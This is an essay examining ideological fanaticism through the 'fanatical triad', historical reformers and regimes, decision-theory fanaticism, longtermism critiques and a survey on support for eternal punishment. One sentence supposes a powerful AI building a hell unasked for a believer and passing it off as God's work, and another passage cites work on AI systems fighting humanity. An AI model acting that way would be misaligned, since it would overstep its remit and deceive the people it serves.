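Many people would never give up certain moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. If firm belief were enough to make someone a fanatic, many of history's most admired reformers would qualify. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, therefore requires all three traits in its definition of fanaticism and calls the combination the fanatical triad.

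One difference is that fanatics are dogmatically certain. They believe they have found a book, party or leader that can't be wrong. Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge used a slogan to make the same claim about Angkar, the organisation that ruled Cambodia.

Fanatics also divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The second group can grow to include people who share most of the fanatics' beliefs. Stalin executed Trotskyists, who were also communists, and ISIS killed Muslims it considered insufficiently pious.

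The last difference is that fanatics are willing to use any means. Most people dislike hurting others, and laws and moral rules hold them back further. Fanatics override these restraints and may even treat mercy as a vice. Robespierre said in 1794 that it was cruel to forgive the oppressors of humanity.

Althaus and his co-authors argue that the most dangerous fanaticism requires high levels of certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence. Someone with a little doubt, like the "Bayesian Nazi", could still change his mind. Someone without hatred would have no motive for mass harm, and someone unwilling to use violence would not act on his hatred.

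This claim is too strong if it covers every kind of mass harm. A man who is 95% sure of his creed can start a massacre before the evidence changes his mind. A critic of the essay pointed to the Mongols, who conquered for empire and tolerated other religions. Althaus and his co-authors replied that such conquerors have no reason to make anyone suffer forever, and are in principle open to compromise. The triad may therefore be a better guide to the far future than to the past. Certainty matters more when a ruler could keep his territory for billions of years, because a ruler who is certain would not change what he did with it, whatever he learned in that time.

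### Other accounts of fanaticism

Philosophers such as Locke and Kant thought a fanatic was someone who held an ideal without wavering, refused to examine it, and claimed an authority for it beyond reason. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, objects that a peaceful and tolerant person could fit this description. He proposes four features instead:

- The fanatic has sacred values, which he will not trade for anything else.
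- He needs to hold them unconditionally to keep his sense of himself intact.
- He feels that they are under threat when other people don't accept them.
- He identifies with a group that shares them.

Katsafanas, in *How Nietzsche's insights can help fight fanaticism*, adds that fanatical thinking rests on a story of resentment towards outsiders.

The sense of threat helps explain why fanatics don't leave others alone. A fanatic may be troubled by unbelief even in a galaxy he will never visit, while a monk who is content with his vows can ignore unbelievers.

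Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Discordant knowing*, Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues (2022) studied people who feel certain of something while believing that most others disagree. Inducing this state of mind about a US presidential election or the morality of abortion made participants more fanatical about the topic. Anti-vaccine fanatics and followers of a fanatical religious group were also more likely to think this way than other people. But someone who opposed slavery in a slaveholding society would have had the same state of mind, so that alone can't be what makes a person dangerous.

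Quassim Cassam, in *Extremism* (2021), also considers what the fanatic believes in. On his account, fanatics have perverted ideals and unwarranted contempt for the ideals and interests of others, which they will trample on, by force if necessary. This makes it easier to tell a Nazi from an abolitionist, but people must first agree on which ideals are perverted. The triad and Katsafanas's account describe how someone holds their values, so people who disagree about morality could still apply both.

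### King, Garrison and Brown

Martin Luther King Jr. had strong moral convictions but is easy to distinguish from a dangerous fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes him as radical for his time but open to evidence, willing to build coalitions across racial lines and opposed to violence. King also said his movement was fighting injustice, not white people.

William Lloyd Garrison, who founded the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* in 1831, is harder to classify. He promised in its first issue not to "retreat a single inch", and he later called the US Constitution an agreement with hell and burned a copy in public. His language divided the country into good and evil as sharply as any fanatic's. But he rejected violence and helped found a pacifist society in 1838. He could also change his mind, and he used the first issue of *The Liberator* to withdraw his earlier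 support for ending slavery gradually.

John Brown comes closest to having all three traits. He believed that God had chosen him to destroy slavery. In 1856 he and his men took five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas at night and killed them with swords. Three years later he raided the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry to start a slave uprising. According to Ralph Waldo Emerson, Brown said it would be better for a whole generation of men, women and children to die violently than for one word of the Golden Rule or the Declaration of Independence to be violated. Yet he showed some restraint in Kansas, where he spared a 16-year-old boy after the boy's mother pleaded for him.

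By the criteria of the triad, Brown was a fanatic or nearly one. By Cassam's account he probably was not, because wanting to free slaves is not perverted. Both judgements are useful, because Brown's cause was just, but a man who thinks that way would be very dangerous if he were wrong. Brown's demand for resources was also limited, since he would have needed no more once every slave was free.

### What conviction does to ordinary people

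Psychologists have found milder versions of some fanatical traits in ordinary people with strong moral convictions. Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis (2005) compared attitudes that people considered moral with attitudes they held just as strongly but did not consider moral. People with stronger moral convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend or, for example, as the owner of a shop they used. They also kept a greater physical distance from people who disagreed with them. In groups whose members disagreed, people with stronger moral convictions showed less goodwill and cooperation, and their groups had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute.

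Moral conviction can also make people care less about how an outcome is achieved. In 2000, US federal agents seized a six-year-old Cuban boy, Elián González, from his relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after the raid. People who had seen the boy's fate as a moral issue judged the fairness of what happened mainly by whether they got the outcome they wanted.

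These findings make conviction harder to distinguish from fanaticism, though avoiding a shopkeeper is very different from wanting him dead. Conviction can also protect people. In a later experiment, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka (2012) exposed opponents of torture to a group that supported it, and those with stronger moral convictions were less likely to give in to the group. A society that discouraged strong conviction to prevent fanaticism might also lose the people most likely to refuse an order to torture.

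### Wanting every galaxy

A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible shares the fanatic's unlimited demand for resources, so we can't tell who is dangerous from demand alone. The table gives rough judgements of five cases.

| Case | Beyond doubt | Sees an evil camp | Any means | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | No | No | No | Limited |
| Garrison | Mostly | Yes | No | Limited |
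| Brown | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Limited |
| Utilitarian who respects others' rights | No | No | No | Unlimited |
| Fanatic who wants the universe to obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited |

Althaus and his co-authors suggest that wanting more without limit may be part of genuine moral concern, and do not consider it a fault in itself. They think fanatics lack humility, moderation, concern for people who disagree with them, and moral limits on how they pursue their goals.

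Those limits can determine whether the utilitarian goes to war. Suppose she has a rival, and a war between them would destroy 20% of all resources. She has a 60% chance of winning everything that remains, so her expected share from fighting is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the original total. If her rival offers her 40% in peace and she cares only about the total number of happy lives, she will fight, even though she doesn't hate anyone and isn't certain of anything. If she refuses to kill for resources, she will take the 40%.

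Even without that rule, they could make a deal. The rival can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% from a war, so any peaceful division that gives her between 48% and 68%, and the rival the rest, is better for both than war. A fanatic who thinks unbelievers must not exist anywhere would refuse even a 99% share.

How dangerous someone with unlimited demand is therefore depends on what he would do with the resources, what he would do to people in his way, and whether he would accept a compromise. The utilitarian is safe on all three counts only while she keeps to her moral rules.

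### Fanaticism in decision theory

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in a different sense, for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain but modest good. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). In his main example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might allow a vast number of happy minds to exist in the distant future.

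If p is the chance of success, V the value of success and v the value of the sure good, then someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble whenever:

p × V > v

Research with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is a better choice than saving one life if success would create more than a trillion lives, each worth as much as the one saved. Wilkinson claims that for any chance above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

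One way to avoid this conclusion is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra life matters less as the total approaches it. But then the donor's choice could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, whom she can't affect. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as HaydenW, Wilkinson treats this as a strong reason to reject such a ceiling in moral decisions, though he accepts that many decision theorists reject fanaticism.

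A fanatic in this sense may have none of the triad's traits. She can give money to a project she is almost sure will fail, which is nearly the opposite of dogmatic certainty. Wilkinson stresses that fanaticism is a view about how to choose, not what to believe, so a good decision-maker would still have to research every way her plan could backfire. But a person could be a fanatic in both senses. Someone who accepts the formula and recognises no moral limits could use a very small chance of an enormous good to justify terrible acts.

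### Could longtermism breed fanatics?

Critics raise this possibility about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should kill to achieve such a reduction. But someone who looked only at the total could think it worth killing a million people, since he would expect to save a hundred times as many.

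The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that longtermism could give people a reason to do almost anything to help humanity survive. He did not accuse current longtermists of wanting atrocities, but noted that Marx had not foreseen that a regime would terrorise people in his name.

Wilkinson answers a similar criticism by saying that longtermism is compatible with absolute rules against doing awful things, and that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* explicitly advises against breaking commonsense moral rules. Althaus and his co-authors concede that effective altruism, the movement that produced much longtermist writing, is abstract enough that it might become fanatical. This is one reason they prefer to promote classical liberalism, which has concrete rules such as the separation of powers.

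These replies show that longtermists can consistently reject atrocities, but not that every future follower will. If someone drops the rules, nothing in the calculation itself would stop them.

### Violence by liberal states

Liberal states have also supported mass violence. In Indonesia in 1965–66, the army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States. Critics of Althaus and his co-authors argue that ideologies held with confidence and presented as rational and universal can be as dangerous as open zealotry.

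Althaus and his co-authors replied that fanatical anti-communism drove American support for the killings, and that this support violated liberal principles. Officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and the government later released documents about them. Critics answered that communists make the same excuse when they say Stalin betrayed communism. Althaus and his co-authors see a difference, because one-party rule and the suppression of class enemies are central to Marxism-Leninism, while liberal governments must break their own rules to do such things.

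This difference is real, but it did not help the victims. The US government released a large set of its embassy's files on the killings only in 2017, about half a century after they happened. The case also shows that people can adopt all three traits of the triad while defending a tolerant ideology, and may find this hard to notice because they see themselves as its defenders.

### Who would apply the label?

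People have long used the word "fanatic" against their opponents. Katsafanas notes that abolitionists and defenders of slavery called each other fanatics, that Kant called Taoists fanatics, and that Nietzsche called Kant one. Hume's list of fanatics included Quakers, who were later among the leading opponents of slavery.

Governments can use such labels to protect themselves. Berger (2024), in *The Social Construction of Extremism*, finds no agreed definition of extremism and says most definitions treat it as fringe or opposed to authority. By those definitions, people who resist a cruel government may count as extremists even though the government does not. In 1967 the FBI began a secret campaign against what it called black nationalist "hate groups", and its targets included King's organisation, which was committed to nonviolence.

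Private organisations can also misapply these labels. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a survivor of genital mutilation who campaigns for women's rights and criticises Islam. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, listed her as an anti-Muslim extremist in 2016. It withdrew the list in 2018 after another person on it threatened to sue.

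The triad is hard to apply. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could count as ideological fanatics. They rely mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, and they think such support usually implies the other two traits. But a respondent who approves of violence against a dictator may be neither dogmatic nor hateful. They call the estimate highly uncertain and say it depends heavily on where one draws the line.

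They also warn against treating fanatics as irredeemable, since many can reform, and against trying to strip them of all power at any cost. A government that tried this would itself be certain it was right, see its opponents as evil and use any means against them. Rules about conduct are harder to abuse than rules against fanaticism, because a court can decide whether someone tortured a prisoner without deciding whether he is a fanatic.

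## What would fanatics want unlimited resources for?

A fanatical cause can use the resources of many galaxies only if there is always more of it to carry out. Some causes can be completed, as John Brown's war on slavery could have been. In 1937 Stalin toasted the complete destruction of all enemies and their kin, and even that aim can be completed unless the regime keeps finding new enemies.

In a forum comment, Althaus suggests that such causes could matter more in a rich world. Much of today's politics is about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. If abundance settles those disputes, the remaining ones may be about what people ultimately want.

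### Conformity and worship

One reason fanatics might want unlimited resources is to make everything conform to their doctrine. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who may ultimately want to rearrange every atom in the universe to suit their ideology. If the doctrine calls for shrines, they could use every star as building material. A doctrine that only forbids things can also create unlimited demand for territory, because its followers may want to control even distant galaxies, and leave most of them empty, to stop unbelievers from settling there and sinning.

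Fanatics may also want as many believers as possible. Nazi Germany's Lebensborn programme promoted births among people the regime considered racially valuable, and religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people. Digital minds would remove the biological limit on the number of believers, and a fanatic who valued each additional worshipper would want the energy of every star to run more of them.

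Few creeds would probably count minds built to praise as believers. A faith that values free conversion may see no merit in them, and Althaus and his co-authors think most fanatical movements would give up growth that compromised their other sacred values. Contented worshippers would also use resources without suffering. But some creeds treat suffering as purifying, and such a movement might impose it on its own faithful, so every added believer would suffer too. Althaus and his co-authors call this scenario far-fetched.

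### Why moral wishes tend to be hungrier

Althaus and his co-authors cite Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) for the claim that moral wishes tend to be more sensitive to scale, and to require more resources, than selfish ones. Shulman was writing about AI systems that might fight humanity. He argued that a system's choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating compared with fighting, which it might win or lose. People might therefore reduce the danger by building systems whose demands they could satisfy with few resources.

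Suppose a man can either have one galaxy for certain or fight for a thousand, with a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If one galaxy already gives him nearly all the comfort he could want, fighting would roughly halve the comfort he can expect. But if he wants as much territory as possible for his creed, fighting gives him an expected 500 galaxies instead of one.

A moral wish, unlike a wish for comfort, can apply wherever there is someone to save, convert or punish. But many moral wishes require only limited resources. Someone who thinks lying is wrong needs no resources to avoid lying, and someone who treats human rights as sacred can be satisfied if nobody kills or tortures anyone.

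Ordinary people's moral wishes also depend surprisingly little on scale. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Shulman's point therefore applies better to people who follow a moral aim to its logical conclusion than to most people who hold one. Fanatics may be more likely to follow their aims that far, since they let fewer other considerations stop them.

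### Little room for sharing

Two groups that each want unlimited resources can sometimes both get what they want from the same resources. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. They could agree to fill the universe with beings who are both blissful and wise, and neither would lose much.

Fanatics' wishes are rarely compatible with other people's. Nazi ideology required the elimination of the Jews, so no shared society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Althaus and his co-authors call fanatics' preferences "fussy" because they rule out most of what other people might want to do. Many religious fundamentalists oppose divorce and homosexuality, and some oppose music and most books. In *Nine Lives* (2018), Aimen Dean recalls that his strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia banned *The Smurfs*, which it considered a Western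 plot.

Each additional rule narrows the options further. If a creed had 20 independent rules and each excluded half of all possible ways of life, it would permit about one in a million:

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1/1,000,000

Real rules overlap and don't each exclude exactly half, but a long list of them still leaves little that outsiders would also choose. A fanatic might reject a galaxy full of extremely happy digital minds as an abomination. If he controlled that galaxy, he could prevent an enormous amount of happiness without making anyone suffer.

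Dividing territory is easier than sharing it, but it won't satisfy a fanatic who minds what happens on the other side of the border.

### Punishment that never ends

Retributivism is common in a mild form. Althaus and his co-authors cite research finding that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. But most want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. For example, someone who thinks a robber deserves ten years in prison doesn't want the robber to serve eleven.

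There can be no limit to how severely fanatics want to punish people, or to how many people they want to punish. *David Althaus's Shortform* says that they may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer, which would be most of humanity. The number of supposed wrongdoers can also keep rising in what the 2026-era literature on fanaticism calls a purity spiral, where members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and denouncing more people.

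If digital minds need as little energy as human brains, punishing a fixed group of them would use very little energy each year. But someone who wants to punish that group forever would always have a reason to collect more stars, because every store of energy eventually runs out and a larger one lasts longer.

### A survey about eternal punishment

Althaus and his co-authors had thought such wishes extremely far-fetched, so they asked people about them. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 for analysis. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

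- If hell doesn't exist, we should create it so that all evil people suffer extremely forever.
- The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- I would create such a system if I could.

The researchers also asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with answers from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. They called respondents "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement (a score of 5 or higher), chose "Forever", and gave a proportion of at least 1%, which is about 80 million people.

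| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of all respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics, so belief in a religious hell can't be the whole explanation.

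Wanting to create hell had a rank correlation of 0.25 with sadism, measured on a scale chosen because it does not mention anyone deserving to suffer. Its correlations with several statements about fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37, and the highest was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, whether or not people agree with them. Rank correlations measure how closely people's ranking on one trait matches their ranking on another. Squaring them gives a rough idea of the overlap, which is about 6% for sadism and at most 14% for fanaticism. Many people who endorsed creating hell were therefore probably neither especially sadistic nor especially fanatical.

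### How far to trust the answers

The researchers excluded about two-thirds of respondents. They dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age, or gave contradictory answers, such as saying that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain forever.

Removing careless respondents is sensible, but those who remain may differ from the general population in other ways. Althaus and his co-authors report roughly similar results under looser and stricter exclusion rules. The 748 people who remained under the strictest rules were somewhat less retributive than those in the main sample, so carelessness may still inflate the main figures.

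Random clicking would not produce these rates. If all seven ratings, all eleven durations and every percentage were equally likely, the chance of meeting the rule for one statement would be:

3/7 × 1/11 × 100/101 ≈ 4%

A person who always chose the most extreme answer would meet the rule but usually fail the check on the two proportions. Someone who read quickly and wanted to express disapproval of evil people could pass everything.

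The rule makes a large difference in the Pakistani sample, where 51% agreed with creating hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Some may have wanted hell as a deterrent rather than as retribution. Only 13% of the Pakistanis surveyed had passed the checks, the lowest rate of any country.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Professional translators worked on the survey, but words such as "evil" and "deserving" may not mean quite the same thing in every language. The researchers recruited British and American participants mainly through one online platform and the others through a different one. The choice of platform can matter a lot. Among Americans, 39% on the first platform were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on the second. The samples were also small, averaging about 180 people per country. At that size, a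 result of 12% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Even a larger and better sample would only measure what people say, and many respondents would probably refuse to create such a system if they had to watch one named person suffer for an afternoon. The survey is good evidence that the idea of eternal punishment appeals to more than a handful of people, but it can't show how many would spend resources on it.

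### Would believers build a hell?

Christianity and Islam together have more than four billion followers, and hell is central to both religions. Some of their most respected texts describe it as just, eternal and crowded. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked, and the Quran describes skin that burns away and grows back so that the punishment continues. In two hadiths, or reported sayings of Muhammad, the damned outnumber the saved by about a hundred to one and a thousand to one, respectively.

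The theological reply is that a human being who built a hell would be committing blasphemy, because Christianity and Islam both hold that God alone created hell and that he reserves judgement for himself. Althaus and his co-authors accept this as orthodox doctrine, and know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell. Many believers also reject the idea of eternal torment. Some Christians think God will eventually save everyone, or that unsaved souls cease to exist, and the Sufi tradition in Islam emphasises mercy.

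Believers who are sure that hell exists also have little reason to create another, since they expect God to punish the wicked anyway. The survey's first statement is therefore odd for devout respondents, who may have agreed with it only to affirm their faith.

But believing that God would judge heretics after death did not stop Christian rulers from burning them for centuries. Althaus and his co-authors suggest several ways someone might go further. A fanatic might see building heaven and hell as an act of devotion that makes scripture come true, as ISIS fought for the unimportant town of Dabiq because of a prophecy. A new sect might read the old texts differently, or a sadist might use them as an excuse. A very powerful AI that wanted to please a believer might build the afterlife he expected without being asked, and present it as God's work.

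These routes are speculative, and each requires someone who breaks with nearly everyone else in his religion. The theological reply is therefore reassuring about ordinary believers, but less so about a single ruler who claims a private revelation, because he would not accept that he was blaspheming.

Secular fanatics have no such doctrine to hold them back. They could cite political crimes to justify punishing "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries". The wish to punish does not require an ideology. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy in which Hitler is paralysed, blinded and kept alive in agony. Sapolsky insists that he would never want to act on it, and his understanding of human behaviour gives him reasons not to. His fantasy also has only one victim, whereas a secular ideology can mark millions of people for punishment.

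### How many fanatics are there?

Althaus and his co-authors reached their estimate of 500 million to a billion fanatics, or 6–12% of humanity, by adding rough figures for four kinds of ideology and allowing for overlap. They intended to use support for ideological violence as a proxy for fanaticism, but the available surveys meant they had to use a different measure for each kind.

| Ideology | Main evidence | Estimate |
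|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalism | Support for Christian "dominion" over American society; support in Africa for violence against civilians in defence of Christianity | 200–250 million |
| Radical Islam | Support for executing people who leave Islam | About 400 million |
| Extreme ethno-nationalism | Very little usable data | 50–400 million |
| Radical communism | A guess at how many Chinese Communist Party members and others are true believers | 5–50 million |

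The estimate depends heavily on the choice of proxy. About 350 million Muslims in the countries surveyed supported the death penalty for leaving Islam, while about 150 million worldwide thought suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. In polls from 2001 to 2007, 7% of Muslims called the attacks of 11 September 2001 completely justified, and about 37% called them at least partly justified. Those percentages of today's two billion Muslims would be 140 million and 740 million people.

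The American measure doesn't mention violence. About 50 million adults agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society, but many of them may only want to win elections. The African figure of roughly 100 million does concern violence, but it is extrapolated from a 2008–2009 survey of 19 countries.

As a check on their estimate, Althaus and his co-authors cite Gallup data from 2008–2010 suggesting that 760 million adults thought it was sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. This figure falls within their range, but the question doesn't measure whether respondents have an ideology, or which one.

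They suggest that wanting eternal torture is arguably fanatical by definition, since it requires great certainty, hatred and a willingness to use extreme measures. By that definition, 11–25% of the respondents to their own survey would be fanatics, about twice the share in their worldwide estimate. Either fanaticism is much more common than they think, or many people who endorse eternal torture in a survey are not fanatics in any sense that would predict what they do.

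The number of fanatics is also a poor guide to how much they control. Althaus and his co-authors consider only three authoritarian states to be clearly under fanatical rule: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

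## What does history show about ideologies that claimed the whole world?

Fanatical governments control only a small part of the world today, but several earlier rulers and movements claimed all of it or refused to say where they would stop. Their histories help show whether a doctrine that sets no limits makes its followers want unlimited territory, and what has held them back.

### The Mongols and heaven's mandate

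In 1246 an envoy brought the Mongol ruler Güyük a letter from Pope Innocent IV asking him to stop attacking Christians. Güyük replied that heaven had given the Mongols every land from sunrise to sunset. He told the pope to come in person with Europe's kings and submit, and said that anyone who refused would be an enemy.

The Mongols claimed the whole world and came closer to ruling it than anyone before them. By 1279 they ruled from Korea to the Black Sea, including all of China and Persia. But their invasions of Japan, Vietnam and Java failed, and in 1260 the Mamluk rulers of Egypt defeated a Mongol army in Palestine. By then Genghis Khan's grandsons were fighting one another over the succession, and the empire soon split into four.

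The doctrine seems to have grown along with the empire. On one account, Genghis Khan at first wanted to rule only Mongolia, and as his victories mounted he came to believe that heaven had chosen him to rule more. He also had other reasons for war. He invaded Central Asia in 1219 after a governor there killed a caravan of merchants he had sent. His successors relaxed their claim to world rule when they needed allies. In 1262 his grandson Hülegü, who had lost Syria to the Mamluks, wrote to Louis IX of France proposing that they attack Egypt together.

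### France's offer to all peoples

On 19 November 1792 the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, offered "fraternity and aid" to every people that wanted to recover its liberty. A month later it told French generals to abolish noble privileges and church tithes wherever they went, and to treat as an enemy any people that preferred its old rulers.

France had been at war with Austria since April 1792, so the offer did not start the war, though it helped to alarm Britain. The offer lasted less than five months. In April 1793, with French armies in retreat, the Convention accepted Danton's proposal that France should not interfere in the government of other countries.

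France then conquered far more territory than it had held while the offer stood. Napoleon made his brothers kings of Holland, Spain and Westphalia, which is hard to reconcile with a crusade against monarchy. He stopped only when a coalition of the other great powers defeated him. Robespierre, the leader most closely associated with terror at home, had opposed the war from the start, warning in January 1792 that nobody loves armed missionaries. The French case is therefore poor evidence that a universal doctrine causes expansion.

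### Why revolutions lead to war but seldom spread

The political scientist Stephen Walt studied seven revolutions in *Revolution and War* (1996). Wars followed in France in 1792, Russia in 1918, China in 1950 and Iran in 1980. In an interview for The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Road to War* (1996), he attributed such wars to a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia" on both sides. The new government and its neighbours each exaggerate how dangerous the other is and how easy it would be to defeat.

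Both mistakes are understandable. Revolutionaries have just won against long odds and expect to do so again. Their neighbours hear from exiles that the new regime is hated and about to collapse, as Walt (2015) explains in *ISIS as Revolutionary State*. Austria and Prussia thought the revolution had left France weak, but mass conscription soon made it the strongest power in Europe. Saddam Hussein made the same mistake when he invaded Iran in 1980, starting a war that lasted eight years and caused a million casualties.

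In that war, the state with the universal doctrine was the one under attack. Counting wars after revolutions therefore exaggerates how often revolutionaries set out to conquer anyone. Walt still gives ideology some weight, since the Turkish, Mexican and American revolutions had less expansionist aims and did not lead to a major international war. But seven cases are too few to separate the effect of ideology from that of their other differences.

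Walt thinks revolutions can spread by conquest or by example, and that only great powers are good at conquest. Revolutions seldom spread by example, because even weak governments are hard to overthrow and a revolution next door puts them on guard. After the Russian Revolution of 1917, European governments suppressed suspected revolutionaries and met some of the working class's demands. Iran has supported armed groups abroad for decades, but as of 2015 it had not successfully reproduced its form of government in any other country.

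If Walt is right, other people's resistance is the main limit on universal movements. That is reassuring in a world full of states, but less so for unclaimed stars, where there would be nobody to resist.

### From world revolution to socialism in one country

Lenin's party founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in 1919 to organise revolution everywhere. Its statutes of 1920 called for an international Soviet republic and accepted the use of armed force to create one. Communists briefly took power in Hungary and Bavaria. After driving a Polish army out of Ukraine, the Red Army marched on Warsaw in the summer of 1920, hoping to carry the revolution to Germany. The Poles defeated it outside the city. A communist rising in Germany failed in 1923.

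In December 1924 Stalin began to argue that the Soviet Union could build socialism on its own. "Socialism in one country" became party policy, and Trotsky, who wanted world revolution, lost the struggle for power. Walt treats this as typical. He says that revolutionary states that survive learn to compromise, and that Mao's China and revolutionary Iran also became fairly cautious abroad.

Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, objects that the Soviet Union took decades to become a normal state, and that its expansion was extremely harsh for the people it came to control. The retreat was also reversible. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943, when he needed Britain and the United States as allies, and within five years his army had helped put communist governments in power across most of eastern Europe.

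How much territory a ruler wants is a poor guide to how he will treat the people he already rules. Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, more than a decade after he adopted "socialism in one country" in place of world revolution. Mao also combined caution abroad with radical policies at home.

### Germany and Japan

Hitler wanted land in the east for German settlers and had no wish to convert other peoples. Historians still disagree about whether he meant to go on to dominate the world. But he believed that races would always fight over living space, so his doctrine set no point at which Germany would have enough land.

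Planners working for Heinrich Himmler drew up Generalplan Ost to settle Germans across Poland and the western Soviet Union. A 1942 version involved expelling about 31 million people over some 30 years. Other officials planned to take so much Soviet grain that they expected tens of millions to starve. Germany never held the territory securely enough to carry out most of this, although around three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity. The Red Army and the western Allies ended the project by destroying the regime.

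The desire for land can't explain everything Germany did. In the spring and summer of 1944, when it was clearly losing the war, Germany used scarce trains to deport more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz. A ruler who wanted only territory would have used those trains for his army.

In Japan, ideology had less to do with the choice of targets. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, before the government based its national policy on the slogan *hakkō ichiu*, "the eight corners of the world under one roof", in 1940. The roof stood for the emperor's rule, and nobody specified how far it would extend.

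Japan attacked Southeast Asia and the United States in December 1941, after the Americans cut off most of its oil. Its instructions for the occupied territories, written the month before, prioritized order, raw materials and supplies for the army. Devotion to the emperor seems to have influenced soldiers' willingness to keep fighting more than Japan's choice of where to fight. The United States destroyed much of Japan's navy, merchant fleet and cities. Japan surrendered in August 1945, days after the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria.

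### ISIS

ISIS proclaimed a caliphate in June 2014, and its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, said it would one day unite Chinese, Americans, Germans and Australians, among others. Its slogan was "lasting and expanding". Walt compared these ambitions with the group's means. ISIS held an area larger than the United Kingdom, but most of it was empty desert. It had perhaps 30,000 reliable troops, an economy about the size of Barbados's, and yearly revenue of about $500 million.

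In 2015, Walt correctly predicted that ISIS would never conquer a substantial part of the Middle East. He also advised the United States to stay in the background and let local actors contain the group, because attempts to destroy revolutionary states often strengthen them. Iraqi and Kurdish-led Syrian forces, with heavy American air support, had taken all of ISIS's territory by March 2019.

ISIS survived as a movement, however. FPRI's *What Would Kennan Do* (2016) had warned that surrounding its territory in Iraq and Syria would not contain it elsewhere. Groups using its name went on fighting in Africa and Afghanistan. Without a state, they had no prospect of ruling the world, but they could still kill many people.

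### Conviction or interest?

States that impose their system on others are not always fanatical. The political scientist John Owen collected more than 200 cases of states doing this over the past five centuries for *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010). In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen says that monarchies, liberal democracies, and communist, fascist, Catholic and Protestant states have all done it, sometimes with lethal force. They thought it was right and would also benefit them. A Protestant prince who helped Protestants into power next door gained an ally and deprived Catholics in his own country of a friendly neighbour.

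If Owen is right, it is a mistake to ask whether ideology drove expansion or merely justified it. When belief and interest both favor a conquest, nobody can tell from the conquest alone which mattered more, so cases in which they conflict are more informative.

Danton, Stalin and Hülegü all set aside a universal claim when pursuing it became too damaging. Hitler and Stalin did the same in 1939, when they agreed to divide Poland. Counterexamples are the deportation of Jews from Hungary and the defence of Dabiq by ISIS fighters, who fought for the town because of a prophecy. Rulers seem to have compromised more readily over territory than over whom they wanted dead, though these few cases can't establish a rule.

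*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran 2021) models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, with hostility between groups adding to the motive. In its data for 1800–2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, and religion had a stronger association than ethnicity. These associations don't show that the beliefs came first, since leaders who want land may stir up religious hatred to get it.

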